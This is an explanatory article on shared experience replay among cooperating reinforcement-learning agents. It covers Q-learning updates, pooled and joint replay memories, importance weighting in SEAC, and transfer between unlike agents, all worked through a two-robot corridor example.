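# Shared experience replay among cooperating reinforcement-learning agents

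## What is a replay memory, and what does it mean for agents to share one?

Shared experience replay is a way of training several reinforcement-learning agents together. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Many agents store their past experience in a *replay memory* (or replay buffer) and train on random samples from it. When agents share a replay memory, each can learn from the others' experience as well as its own. Researchers use the term "shared experience replay" for several different designs, and a result about one may not hold for another.

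### Rewards, values and the TD error

An *agent* is whatever makes the decisions, and its *environment* is everything it acts on. At each step, the agent receives an observation, picks an action, and gets back a reward and a new observation. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to pick actions. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the agent's goal as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. A policy's *value function* gives this expected sum from a given starting point. Most methods also multiply a reward by a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, for each step it is delayed. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps later counts as 0.81.

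Suppose two robots, A and B, are in a corridor of five cells numbered 1 to 5. Each end cell has a button, and a door opens if the robots stand on both buttons at the same time. The team then gets a reward of 1 and the episode (one attempt from start to finish) ends. Every other step gives a reward of 0. A robot can move left, move right or stay, and it sees only the number of its own cell.

A *transition* is one step of experience, consisting of what the agent observed, what it did, the reward it got and what it observed next. If agent A moves left from cell 2 while the door stays shut, its transition is (2, left, 0, 1).

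Q-learning, a method that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, turns transitions into a policy. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how much reward will follow if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can from then on. After each transition (s, a, r, s′) it corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The part in square brackets is the *TD error* (temporal-difference error), the gap between the old estimate and an estimate based on the reward and the next state. The learning rate α sets how much of this gap the agent closes with each update.

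Suppose γ = 0.9, α = 0.1, A's estimate for moving left from cell 2 is 0.40, and its highest estimate in cell 1 is 0.70, for staying there. The transition (2, left, 0, 1) implies a value of 0 + 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.63. The TD error is 0.23, so the estimate rises to 0.423. On the next step A stays on its button, B reaches cell 5, and the door opens. The episode is over, so there is no next-state value to add and the implied value is the reward, 1. The TD error is 0.30, so A's estimate for staying in cell 1 rises from 0.70 to 0.73.

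If A now runs the update on the earlier transition again, the implied value is 0.9 × 0.73 = 0.657, the TD error is 0.234, and the estimate rises to about 0.446. An old step is still useful the second time because the estimate for the next cell has changed in the meantime. The effect of the reward spreads backwards along the corridor, one cell per update.

### Why agents replay old experience

The name "experience replay" comes from *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (Lin, 1992). Lin trained simulated agents to survive among food, obstacles and moving enemies. Basic Q-learning adjusts the network once for each experience, then discards it. Lin thought this wasteful, since some experiences are rare and others, such as those that involve damage, are harmful to obtain. His agents stored their experiences and repeatedly presented them to the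 learning algorithm. He also noted that replay spreads credit and blame faster if the agent goes through a sequence backward, as A did above when it updated cell 1 and then returned to cell 2.

According to Lin, replay helps only if the laws of the environment do not change, or at least not rapidly, because otherwise old experience may become irrelevant or even harmful.

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015), in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, brought replay into deep learning. Their *deep Q-network*, or DQN, learned 49 Atari games from the pixels and the score alone. A table of Q-values is hopeless when the observation is a screen image, so a neural network takes in the image and puts out one estimate for each possible action. Training shrinks the squared TD error

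$$\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\big)^2$$

where θ stands for the network's weights and θ⁻ for an older copy of them, the *target network*, which the algorithm refreshes only every so often. The replay memory held the most recent million frames, each update used a *minibatch* of 32 transitions drawn uniformly at random, and γ was 0.99. After 50 million frames per game, about 38 days of play, the DQN had passed 75% of a professional human tester's score on 29 of the 49 games.

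The memory was introduced partly to reuse data and partly to reduce the correlation between consecutive samples. A robot that spends twenty steps near the left end of the corridor produces twenty nearly identical transitions, and a network that trains on them in order adjusts to the left end and loses some of what it had learned about the right. Sampling at random from a long memory mixes transitions from both ends, which lowers the variance of the updates.

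Mnih and colleagues also worried about a feedback loop. If the best action is currently "move left", the new data come mostly from the left-hand side; if the estimates then change to favour "move right", the data shift to the right. The network can get stuck, or its estimates can grow without limit. A long memory reduces these swings by averaging over many past versions of the policy. The team tested replay and the target network by training agents with each switched on or off, at several learning rates, and scores were lower when either was missing.

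### On-policy and off-policy data

Data are *on-policy* if the policy now in training produced them, and *off-policy* if any other policy did. Everything in a replay memory is off-policy to some degree, because the network has changed since the agent acted. Q-learning can use such data because its update takes the best next action according to the current estimates, whatever the agent did next. A method that estimates the value of its own current policy can be misled by old data. Lin gives the example of an agent that once picked a bad action in some state but now picks a good one. If it replays the bad action a few times, it will underestimate the state's value.

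Lin tested how much off-policy data is too much by replaying an old action only if the current policy would still choose it with some minimum probability. The learner that estimated the value of its own policy did best with a minimum of about 0.2. His Q-learner worked about equally well at 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, but did badly with no minimum. This shouldn't happen with a table of values, because updating one entry leaves the others unchanged. In a neural network, each adjustment for one state also changes the output for others, so a long run of bad experiences can lower estimates that were accurate.

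This matters for sharing because a teammate's experience is off-policy data too. Another policy produced it, possibly one quite unlike the learner's own.

### Several agents, one reward

A cooperative task, as Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it, is one in which all agents receive a single joint reward. That reward depends on the true state of the environment and on the actions of everyone at once. Each agent still has to choose its own action from what it has itself observed. In the corridor, A cannot see whether B is on the far button. (When agents need to remember earlier observations, the memory usually holds whole episodes or stretches of them, so that a network with an internal memory can read them in order.)

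The simplest way to train a team is *independent learning*, in which each agent trains its own network on its own experience and treats the others as part of the environment. *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) traces the Q-learning form of this approach to Tan's 1993 work. When the agents use replay memories, each has its own private one.

Amato explains that such an agent's estimate for an action is an average over what its teammates were doing when it took that action. Suppose A waits on its button in cell 1, and on each step B has a one-in-four chance of arriving at the other end. A's value for waiting settles at about 0.77. If B improves and arrives half the time, the right value becomes about 0.91, although A's own behaviour has not changed. This drift is *non-stationarity*, and it breaks Lin's condition, so stored data go out of date as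 teammates learn. Amato adds that Q-learning converges under mild assumptions for a single agent that sees the full state, but has no such guarantee for independent learners in a team, though it often does well anyway.

### Three ways to share a memory

As the door opens, A stays in cell 1 and B moves right from cell 4 to cell 5. What goes into the memory, and whose network changes as a result?

| Arrangement | What the memory stores for this moment | Which networks learn from it |
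|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | (1, stay, 1, 1) in A's memory; (4, right, 1, 5) in B's | A's network from A's entry, B's from B's |
| Joint memory, centralised learner | One entry: cells (1, 4), actions (stay, right), reward 1, next cells (1, 5) | Both, through one error for the team |
| Pooled memory, one network | (1, stay, 1, 1) and (4, right, 1, 5) as separate entries | The single network that both robots use |
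| Pooled memory, separate networks | The same two separate entries | A's and B's networks, each from both entries |

A *joint memory* stores the agents' simultaneous experiences together. It suits methods that train the team centrally, with access to everyone's information, and then let each agent act alone. The easiest of these to follow is value decomposition networks (VDN), which Sunehag and colleagues introduced in 2017. Each agent has a network that scores its own actions, and the algorithm adds the scores to estimate the value for the team. Say A's network gives 0.5 for staying and B's gives 0.3 for moving right, so the team estimate is 0.8. If the reward is 1, the algorithm uses the single TD error of 0.2 to adjust both networks. Two independent learners with the same estimates would compute errors of 0.5 and 0.7 from the same event, because each would compare its own estimate with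 the whole reward.

QMIX, another method that Amato describes, replaces the sum with a small *mixing network*. Its weights cannot be negative, so the team's estimate never falls when one agent's score rises, and each agent can still pick its own best action without consulting the others. The mixing network also takes the true state of the environment as input, so the memory has to store that too. The mixing network is not needed after training. MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient) belongs to a related class of methods in which a central *critic*, a network that estimates values for the whole team, guides the training of a separate policy for each agent. The critic needs as input what all the agents observed and did at the same moment, which a joint entry records.

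Each agent can also keep its own part of a joint memory, without exchanging data with the others. In a scheme that Amato takes from a 2017 paper by Omidshafiei and colleagues, every agent stores its transitions by episode and time step, and all agents use the same random seed, so they always sample the same moments. Sampling private memories independently had made training noisy, because the agents were updating on different events.

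A joint memory does not by itself let one agent learn from another's experience. If A and B have separate networks, A's network still receives only A's cells and actions, but it gets a better error signal. Some teams use a single network for all agents along with a joint memory, which Amato treats as a separate design choice.

A *pooled memory* stores individual transitions without recording which ones happened at the same time, and any agent can draw any of them. It is most often used with *parameter sharing*, where all agents act with and train one network. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a simple version of this design. Every agent adds its transitions to one buffer, the algorithm draws minibatches uniformly from it, and each update to the single deep Q-network mixes signals from the whole population. The agents can still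 behave differently because they observe different things, though they may not cooperate well. Some designs also feed the network each agent's index number to help it distinguish between them.

A pooled memory can instead train a separate network for each agent. A may then draw B's entry (4, right, 1, 5) and learn that moving right from cell 4 earns a reward, without ever having been there. In this corridor the entry holds for A more or less as it did for B, provided an agent is standing on cell 1, which the entry doesn't record. If B could move two cells at a time, or got a different reward for the same action, A would learn something false about the results of its own actions.

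*Test-Time Training Scaling Laws for Chemical Exploration in Drug Design* (2025) describes several versions of this arrangement for groups of agents that search for molecules, each with its own policy. In the baseline, every agent has an independent buffer. One alternative has all the agents share one buffer, and another adds a bonus for states that the shared buffer does not yet contain. A further version instead purges the buffers so that no two hold the same state, to keep the agents' experiences separate.

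Copying transitions from one agent's memory into another's has much the same effect as keeping a common pool, and it lets the designer choose what to copy. *Share-all* copies every transition, while *selective sharing* copies only a chosen few. The choice changes the *own-data share*, the fraction of an agent's training samples that it generated itself. If N agents contribute equally to one pool and draw from it uniformly, that fraction is 1/N, which is half for the two robots and a tenth for a team of ten.

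### Measuring coordination and stability

Agents can each have accurate value estimates and still coordinate badly. If both robots start in cell 3, A can go left while B goes right, or the other way round, and either plan opens the door in two moves. Left and right are therefore equally good for each robot, and its estimates may be exactly correct. But if both happen to choose left, they end up in the same cell and the door stays shut. Amato describes this problem for agents that learn only individual Q-values. They cannot tell from those values which of the equally good plans the others are following.

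Coordination therefore has to be measured on the team. The usual measure is the *team return*, the total reward the team collects in an episode. For tasks that can only succeed or fail, the *joint success rate* serves the same purpose. If the door opens in 80 test episodes out of 100, the rate is 0.8.

Stability concerns how training reaches its result, and the most informative of its several measures is probably the variation across runs. Training starts from random weights and uses random exploration, so the same algorithm can turn out differently each time. Five runs that all reach a success rate of 0.8 have the same average as four that reach 1.0 and one that never opens the door, but the standard deviation is 0 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. The error bars that Mnih and colleagues give for their Atari results instead show the spread over test episodes of one trained agent.

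*TD-error variance* measures how noisy training is. If the errors scatter widely across successive minibatches, each update pulls the network in a new direction. Low variance doesn't always mean that training is going well, though. Robots that have never opened the door and expect a value of 0 everywhere have TD errors of exactly zero, but they don't coordinate at all.

*Oscillation* means that, within a single run, the return or the value estimates swing up and down instead of settling, as in the left-and-right feedback loop above. In extreme cases the estimates diverge, growing far beyond any reward the task could give. In the corridor, a team can earn at most 1 per episode, so an estimate of 5 would mean that training had gone wrong.

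## How can one agent learn from another agent's experience, and when is that valid?

An agent learns from a teammate's transition by applying its ordinary update to that transition as if the experience were its own. This is valid if the same action would have had the same result for the learner. Teams rarely meet that condition exactly, because the result often depends on what other agents were doing at the time.

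### An update on a teammate's transition

In the corridor example, robot A is agent 1 and robot B is agent 2. Agent 2 moves right from cell 4 to cell 5 while agent 1 is still away from its own button. The door stays shut, and the entry (4, right, 0, 5) goes into the pooled memory. Agent 1, which has never been to that end of the corridor, later draws this entry in a minibatch.

Agent 1 looks up its own estimate for moving right from cell 4, say 0.20, and its highest estimate in cell 5, say 0.50. With a reward of 0 and a discount factor of 0.9, the target value is 0 + 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45. The TD error is 0.25, so a learning rate of 0.1 raises the estimate to 0.225. Agent 2 supplied only the four items in the entry. The calculation doesn't use Agent 2's estimates or its probability of choosing to move right.

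Leaving out that probability is valid here because Agent 1 is estimating what follows if it moves right from cell 4. Agent 2's habits affect how often such entries appear in the memory, but not what happens after the move. *Importance Sampling based Exploration in Q Learning* (2021) explains more generally that in a one-step method the sampled action influences only the reward and the next state, so the update needs no correction for the policy that picked it. According to *n-step Bootstrapping*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, the learner can learn fully from the result of an action even if its own policy would never take it.

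Tabular Q-learning, which stores its values in a table, is guaranteed to reach the optimal values however the agent behaves, provided it keeps trying every action in every state (McGill University lecture notes, *More on Q-learning*, 2026). The guarantee does not hold for neural networks, as Lin's trouble with long runs of bad experiences showed.

*Importance Sampling based Exploration in Q Learning* adds that the exemption ends, and a correction becomes necessary again, if the sampling changes the random events that determine the next state. This matters for teams because, from agent 1's point of view, its teammate's behaviour is one of those random events. Agent 2 recorded its data with agent 1 as its teammate, but agent 1 acts alongside agent 2, which may behave quite differently.

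A second limit applies to the *n-step returns* used by many algorithms, which add up several recorded rewards and then an estimate of the rewards that follow. Suppose agent 2 moves right from cell 3 to cell 4 and then, while exploring, steps back to cell 3. Agent 1's best estimates are 0.60 in cell 4 and 0.54 in cell 3. The one-step update values the first move at 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.54. The two-step update values it at 0.81 × 0.54, or about 0.44, because it includes a retreat that agent 1 would not have made. Multi-step Q-learning does not correct for this mismatch, and *Understanding Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that it is then unclear which policy the resulting values describe. Deep Q-networks avoid the problem by using single-step returns, as *SACn* (2025) notes.

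### Why a policy gradient needs a weight

A *policy-gradient* method adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. The common *actor-critic* form trains a policy network, the actor, using a critic that estimates the value of each state. If an action turns out better than the critic's estimate, training makes that action more likely.

Suppose agent 1 trains this way on the same entry, (4, right, 0, 5), and its critic gives 0.40 for cell 4 and 0.50 for cell 5. The step is worth 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45, which is 0.05 better than expected, so the actor should make moving right from cell 4 a little more likely. The difficulty is deciding how much weight to give this entry, because a policy gradient is an average over the actions the agent itself would choose, weighted by how often it would choose them. Suppose agent 2 moves right 90% of the time in cell 4 and otherwise stays, while agent 1 moves right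 only 60% of the time. Agent 2's data then contain too many moves to the right and too few stays to estimate agent 1's gradient correctly without reweighting.

The correction takes two lines. Let g(a) be whatever the update computes for action a, and let π₁ and π₂ be the two agents' policies:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_1}[g(a)] &= \sum_a \pi_1(a\mid s)\,g(a) = \sum_a \pi_2(a\mid s)\,\frac{\pi_1(a\mid s)}{\pi_2(a\mid s)}\,g(a)\\
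&= \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_2}\!\left[\frac{\pi_1(a\mid s)}{\pi_2(a\mid s)}\,g(a)\right]
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line multiplies and divides by agent 2's probability. The second treats the sum as an average over agent 2's actions. The ratio of agent 1's probability to agent 2's is the *importance weight*. In the example it is 0.6/0.9, about 0.67, for moving right and 0.4/0.1 = 4 for staying. Over 100 visits to cell 4, agent 2's 90 moves to the right count as 60 and its 10 stays count as 40, which matches agent 1's proportions. The entry above therefore changes agent 1's actor two thirds as much as it would without the weight.

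The critic's update also needs the importance weight, because the value of a state depends on which actions the agent will take there. Q-learning doesn't need the weight because it learns a separate value for each action.

Importance weighting works only if agent 2 sometimes takes every action that agent 1 might take, because no weight can make up for entries that don't exist. McGill's notes call this requirement *coverage*. Rare actions also cause trouble. If agent 2 stayed in cell 4 only once in a hundred visits, that single entry would carry a weight of 40 and could outweigh the rest of its minibatch. Importance weights have no upper limit, and *SACn* warns that they can destabilise training. Some designs therefore clip them. *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models that share attempts.

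### The assumptions behind the swap

Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (2020) apply this weight between teammates in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, SEAC, trains each agent on its own data plus weighted data from the others. In one warehouse task, most weights stayed between 0.5 and 1.5 because agents that learn from the same events end up with similar policies. They also tried sharing experience in Q-learning without the weights and saw smaller gains.

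An appendix to the paper derives the method for two agents that both see the full state. When agent 2 takes action a₂ in state s, agent 1 should learn to take a₂ in the mirrored state f(s), where the two agents have swapped places. It shouldn't learn to take a₂ in s, because it was in a different position there. If s is the corridor with agent 1 in cell 1 and agent 2 in cell 4, then f(s) has agent 1 in cell 4 and agent 2 in cell 1.

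The *symmetry* assumption is that such a function exists and that the game runs the same way after the swap. Writing P for the probability of the next state and R¹ and R² for the two agents' rewards:

$$
\begin{aligned}
P(s'\mid s,(a_1,a_2)) &= P(f(s')\mid f(s),(a_2,a_1))\\
R^2(s,(a_1,a_2),s') &= R^1(f(s),(a_2,a_1),f(s'))
\end{aligned}
$$

The corridor passes this test. If the robots swap places and actions, the door opens exactly when it would have before, and each robot gets the reward the other would have had. Designers seldom have to program f. For example, a robot in the warehouse task observes a 3 × 3 square centred on itself, so feeding agent 2's observation to agent 1's network already puts agent 1 in agent 2's place.

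The second assumption is *reward independence*: an agent perceives its reward as depending only on its own action, with other agents as part of the environment. In symbols, with a dot for whatever the other agent did,

$$
\hat R^1(s,a,s') = R^1(s,(a,\cdot),s')
$$

and likewise for agent 2. The derivation needs this because the swap also changes the partner. Agent 2 earned its reward alongside agent 1, whereas agent 1 in the mirrored state would be playing alongside agent 2. The importance weight π₁(a₂ | f(s)) / π₂(a₂ | s) corrects for who chose a₂, and it does nothing about who the partner was. If the partner has no effect on the reward, agent 2's recorded reward can stand in for the one agent 1 would have received. (A partner can also affect the next state. The assumption doesn't cover that, and the derivation leaves it inside the environment.)

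The corridor fails this second test because the door needs both robots. Some of the tasks Christianos and colleagues used to test SEAC also fail it. In their predator-prey game, for example, a predator earns nothing unless at least two predators are next to the prey, but SEAC still learned the game. The assumptions are sufficient for the derivation, but sharing can still work when one of them is false.

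Gerstgrasser, Danino and Keren (2024), in *Selectively Sharing Experiences Improves Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, set a weaker condition. Their method requires an *anonymous* game, in which all agents have the same observations and actions and the environment reacts identically to each. One agent's transition is then meaningful to another without modification, though they note that this doesn't mean all agents should behave alike.

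### When the reward needs a teammate

A one-step game shows what happens when symmetry holds but reward independence fails. Two agents simultaneously decide whether to press a button. An agent that presses loses 0.4 and also receives 1 if both press, while an agent that doesn't press gets 0. Agent 1 currently presses 80% of the time and agent 2 presses 30% of the time, independently of each other.

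In 100 rounds they both press about 0.8 × 0.3 × 100 = 24 times. The three memories then contain the following:

| Memory | Presses | Presses that paid | Average payment per press | After the cost of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's own | 80 | 24 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Agent 2's own | 30 | 24 | 0.80 | +0.40 |
| Pooled | 110 | 48 | 0.44 | +0.04 |

Agent 1's own figure is right. Its partner presses 30% of the time, so a press earns an average reward of 0.30, which is less than the penalty for pressing. The pooled figure of 48/110 is too high for agent 1 and too low for agent 2.

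When each agent acts on what it has learned from its own separate memory, agent 1 stops pressing. Agent 2's presses then stop earning reward, so it also stops once its data reflect the change, and both agents end up with 0. With the pooled memory, both agents estimate that pressing is slightly better than not pressing. As each presses more often, the other's presses are rewarded more often, and they can end up pressing every time and getting 0.6 each. The pooled data misrepresent agent 1's current partner, but they can lead both agents to the better joint outcome.

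Importance weights on the agents' own actions would not remove this error. Each of agent 2's presses would get a weight of 0.8/0.3 for agent 1, so its 30 presses would count as 80 and its 24 successes as 64. The weighted average would be (24 + 64)/160 = 0.55, which is further from the truth than the unweighted average. An accurate correction has to use the partners' probabilities instead. Agent 2's partner pressed 80% of the time, while agent 1's partner presses 30% of the time. A round in which the partner pressed therefore gets a weight of 0.3/0.8, and a round in which it didn't gets 0.7/0.2. Agent 2's 24 successes then count as 9 and its 6 failures as 21, so the average is 9/30 = 0.30. This is the true value, and it would lead agent 1 to stop pressing.

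The bias in pooled data does not help in general. If the agents press with probabilities p and q, the pooled average payment for a press is 2pq/(p + q), which is closer to the lower of the two probabilities unless they are equal. Suppose agent 1 presses 95% of the time and agent 2 only 10%. The pooled estimate is about 0.18, well below the cost of a press, so both agents learn to stop. Using only its own memory, agent 2 would have seen an average payment of 0.95 and pressed more. If agent 2 changed quickly enough, agent 1 might have noticed before it stopped pressing. The same pooling that helped the first pair can therefore remove the second pair's only chance of learning to press together. If the button instead paid only an agent that pressed alone, a pooled estimate could lead both agents to press at once.

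The bias helped in the first case because both agents could still change their behavior and the pool happened to contain enough successes to outweigh the penalty. An agent that stores only its own observations, actions and rewards cannot detect either condition.

### When the agents are not alike

Symmetry can fail in several ways. Hu, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define five ways in which agents can differ, and four of them concern the environment. Each would put a different kind of false lesson into the corridor's memory:

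| Difference | Example | Agent 2's entry | What agent 1 would wrongly learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Agent 2 numbers the cells from the right | (2, right, 0, 1) | Moving right from cell 2 leads to cell 1 |
| Response to the environment | Agent 2 moves two cells at a time | (3, right, 0, 5) | It can reach the button from cell 3 in one move |
| Effect on the environment | Agent 2 is too light to hold a button down | (4, right, 0, 5), even with agent 1 on the other button | Reaching the far button never opens the door |
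| Objective | Agent 2 pays 0.1 for each move | (4, right, −0.1, 5) | Moving is costly |

The fifth difference is in policy, meaning that two agents act differently on the same observation. It does not break symmetry, and it is the only difference that importance weights are designed to correct.

Hu and colleagues also measure how far apart two agents are, and use this distance to decide which agents should share a network. They calculate it by averaging the difference between, for example, the agents' transition functions over the situations that come up in training. In a test with two groups of two agents, the distances within a group were much smaller than those between groups. The same measure might work equally well for deciding which agents should share transitions.

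Some differences between agents don't invalidate sharing if the observation includes them. In one of Christianos and colleagues' tasks, the agents have different skill levels, and a strong agent can collect food that a weak one cannot. But every agent observes all the levels, so swapping the agents also swaps their levels, and a weak agent can learn from a strong agent's transition what it could do if it were strong.

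### Transfer between unlike agents and tasks

*Transfer* is learning from data gathered by a different agent or in a different task. It is called *negative transfer* when it leaves the learner worse off. Castagna's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studies transfer among agents that are all still learning, with no trained expert to copy. At each transfer step, the method selects one agent as the source, either the one with the best recent scores or the one least uncertain about its own experience. The others receive a batch of the source's transitions, and each keeps only those that look most useful to it, for instance those it is much less certain about than the source is.

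The method assumes agents with the same observations, actions and goals, and it helped in three of four test environments. The fourth was a simulation of 200 shared taxis in Manhattan, based on real trip records, where Castagna also tried the method on agents that had learned under different conditions. When four agents each controlled a separate zone of the city, sharing led the taxis to serve slightly fewer requests and drive farther empty. When two agents learned on morning demand and two on evening demand in the same area, sharing increased the number of requests served in the evening.

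Differences between zones can't fully explain why transitions seemed to transfer better between times of day than between places, because a rival method that took advice from experts trained in the same zone did worst of all in the first experiment. In the second experiment, the selection rule chose the same agent as the source most of the time, and Castagna considers the uncertainty measure unsuitable for choosing between agents with different experience.

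When agents differ, the learner can filter the transitions it borrows or adjust their rewards so that steps it couldn't reproduce become less attractive. *MOBODY* (2025) argues that both methods leave the learner unable to explore much of its own environment, and instead trains a model of the learner's dynamics with help from the borrowed data.

A third response is to repair the transition. *Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction* (2026) keeps the recorded change of state and works out which action would have produced it for the learner. If agent 2's controls are reversed, for example, its memory might contain (4, left, 0, 5). A model trained on agent 1's own data would infer that agent 1 must move right to get from cell 4 to cell 5, and the entry would become (4, right, 0, 5). A second model re-estimates the reward for the new action. The method corrects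 transitions selectively, guided by a model of the learner's own dynamics.

Sometimes an agent cannot copy another agent's transition with a single action, as when agent 2 jumps from cell 3 to cell 5 and agent 1 cannot. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, describes a method for this case. The learner first checks whether it has experienced anything like the expert's transition. If it hasn't, it searches its own replay memory for a short sequence of steps that rejoins the expert's path. Agent 1 would find the two moves from cell 3 to 4 and from 4 to 5.

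Different tasks often have observations of different sizes, so a transition stored in one task cannot be used directly in another. For example, a StarCraft unit in a team of eight observes more teammates than one in a team of three. *ASALT* (Akula, Perepu and colleagues, 2026) transfers what the old agents' networks have learned instead of their transitions. Small networks called adapters convert the new team's observations into a form that the old, frozen networks can process, and the new agents use those networks' internal signals while they learn. The new agents needed fewer steps than agents trained by competing methods, but the benefit depended on how mismatched the two tasks were.

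Abe, Osa and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct test of pooling data across bodies in *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets*. They recorded a million steps from each of 16 simulated robots, nine with four legs, six with two and one with six. They trained one policy on all the data, with a description of each robot's body as part of the input, and compared it with policies trained on one robot's data alone. On recordings of expert walking, the two approaches scored almost the same, averaging 63.35 for pooled training and 63.30 for separate training.

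On data in which 70% of the steps came from early, clumsy training, the averages were still close, at 37.57 and 39.42, but individual robots' scores changed sharply in both directions. The four-legged Unitree Go2 rose from 13.76 to 52.39, while the two-legged Unitree H1 fell from 54.47 to 6.00 and the Unitree G1 from 78.93 to 0.86. Four of the nine four-legged robots improved greatly, and all four had scored below 16 when trained alone. The other five had already learned to walk from their own data, and their scores barely changed.

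Every transition in this pool was correct for the body that produced it, and the network had information identifying that body. The harm came from training one network on all the transitions. Abe and colleagues found that updates for different robots often pushed the shared weights in opposite directions, and that this happened more often as the share of poor data and the variety of bodies grew. They grouped the robots by body similarity and updated the policy one group at a time, which improved results by up to 39.8%.

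Fakhari Zavareh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Soft Embodiment Grouping for Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning*, revised the groups during training, based on which robots' updates agreed at the time. On the poor-quality data, the average score rose from 48.28 with fixed groups to 52.79, and the standard deviation over five runs fell from 5.88 to 2.13. On expert data, and on data sampled from the whole course of training, the new method was not consistently better than fixed groups.

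## Does sharing experience help agents find rare rewards?

Sharing experience usually helps, and in the main experiments it helped most where rewards were rarest. The strongest evidence comes from SEAC, the actor-critic algorithm of Christianos and colleagues, which beat independent learning by a wide margin on several tasks. It is less clear why SEAC did better, because agents that share experience also train on more data.

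Researchers call a reward *sparse* if most transitions earn nothing. Suppose four robots wander around a warehouse, and each makes a lucky delivery about once every 10,000 steps. In that time, an independent robot sees about one success, while each robot in a sharing team sees about four. At first, sharing lets all four networks learn from each lucky delivery but doesn't make these deliveries more frequent.

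If a reward needs several agents at once, sharing gives each agent the others' experience of a success but no additional successes. When the corridor's door opens, both robots receive the reward at the same moment, so each already has that success in its own experience. Sharing lets the robot that was standing on the left-hand button also learn how to approach the right-hand one.

### Tan's hunters

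*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, 1993) compared cooperating learners with the same number of independent ones. The learners were hunters that chased randomly moving prey around a small grid, using one-step Q-learning with a table of values. Each hunter observed the relative position of the nearest prey within a limited distance. Catching a prey earned a reward, and every other move carried a small penalty. Each trial lasted until the first capture, so every trial contained a reward, and rewards were not very rare.

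The hunters could share their current sensations, their policies or their past episodes. Tan first tested shared sensations by giving a lone hunter a scout that moved at random and could not catch anything. When the hunter saw no prey itself, it used the scout's sighting. The scout helped the hunter catch prey in fewer steps, and the advantage grew with the distance the scout could see.

Tan then had two hunters scout for each other, and this sharing sometimes slowed learning. At the shortest visual range, the scouting pair learned more slowly than an independent pair and did no better after training, because a hunter couldn't stay near a prey long enough for its partner to learn to catch up. At the middle range, the two pairs performed equally well during training, but the scouts did better afterwards. At the longest range, the scouts did better both during and after training.

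To test sharing policies and episodes, Tan used two hunters and one prey that either hunter could catch alone. Some pairs used a single common policy, and others averaged their policies every 10, 50 or 200 steps. In pairs that exchanged episodes, a hunter that caught the prey sent its partner the sequence of sensations, actions and rewards that led to the capture. The partner replayed the sequence in order and updated its own values. This doubled the hunters' learning experience, although they shared only successful episodes.

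All of these pairs learned faster than independent hunters, but the independent hunters eventually performed as well. No method of sharing between learners was clearly better than the others. The fastest learners received episodes from an expert hunter that always took the shortest path to the prey. Tan noted that hunters with different visual ranges can also share episodes if each can interpret the other's data, whereas sharing policies requires similar agents.

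In the last experiments, two hunters had to close in on a prey together. With two prey on the grid, independent hunters often chased different ones and failed, and their performance fluctuated without improving much. Hunters that could also see each other started more slowly, because they had many more situations to learn about, but soon overtook the independent pair. Those that shared sensations as well started slowest and finished best. These results suggest that agents benefit from knowing where their partner is and what it senses. Tan didn't try exchanging episodes on these joint tasks, so the results don't show whether a partner's past experience helps when success needs both agents.

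More coordination during training does not always help, even in a simple grid. Atif, Haji and colleagues (2026), in *Embodiment-Induced Coordination Regimes in Tabular Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, compared independent Q-learning with a centralised version that learns one value for each combination of the agents' actions. Both versions used the full state of an 8 × 8 grid and trained for 40,000 episodes, with ten seeds. When predators and prey moved at the same speed, episodes were shortest if both sides learned independently, though weaker prey may account for some of this, since the prey were learning too. Neither version shared transitions, so the experiment doesn't test sharing, but it shows that independent learning can be a strong baseline.

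### How SEAC trains each agent

SEAC gives every agent its own actor and its own critic. The agents act for a few steps, and then each updates its networks on its own data and everyone else's. Let π_i and V_i be agent i's policy and value estimate, and let agent k's latest transition be (oᵏ, aᵏ, rᵏ, õᵏ), where õᵏ is the next observation. Agent i judges that transition with its own critic:

$$
\delta_i^k = r^k + \gamma V_i(\tilde o^k) - V_i(o^k)
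$$

This is the TD error. The importance weight is the same ratio as before, with agent i learning from agent k:

$$
w_i^k = \frac{\pi_i(a^k\mid o^k)}{\pi_k(a^k\mid o^k)}
$$

Agent i then adjusts its actor to reduce the policy loss

$$
L_i^{\text{policy}} = -\,\delta_i^i \log \pi_i(a^i\mid o^i)\;-\;\lambda\sum_{k\neq i} w_i^k\,\delta_i^k \log \pi_i(a^k\mid o^k)
$$

and its critic to reduce the value loss

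$$
L_i^{\text{value}} = \big(\delta_i^i\big)^2 + \lambda\sum_{k\neq i} w_i^k\,\big(\delta_i^k\big)^2
$$

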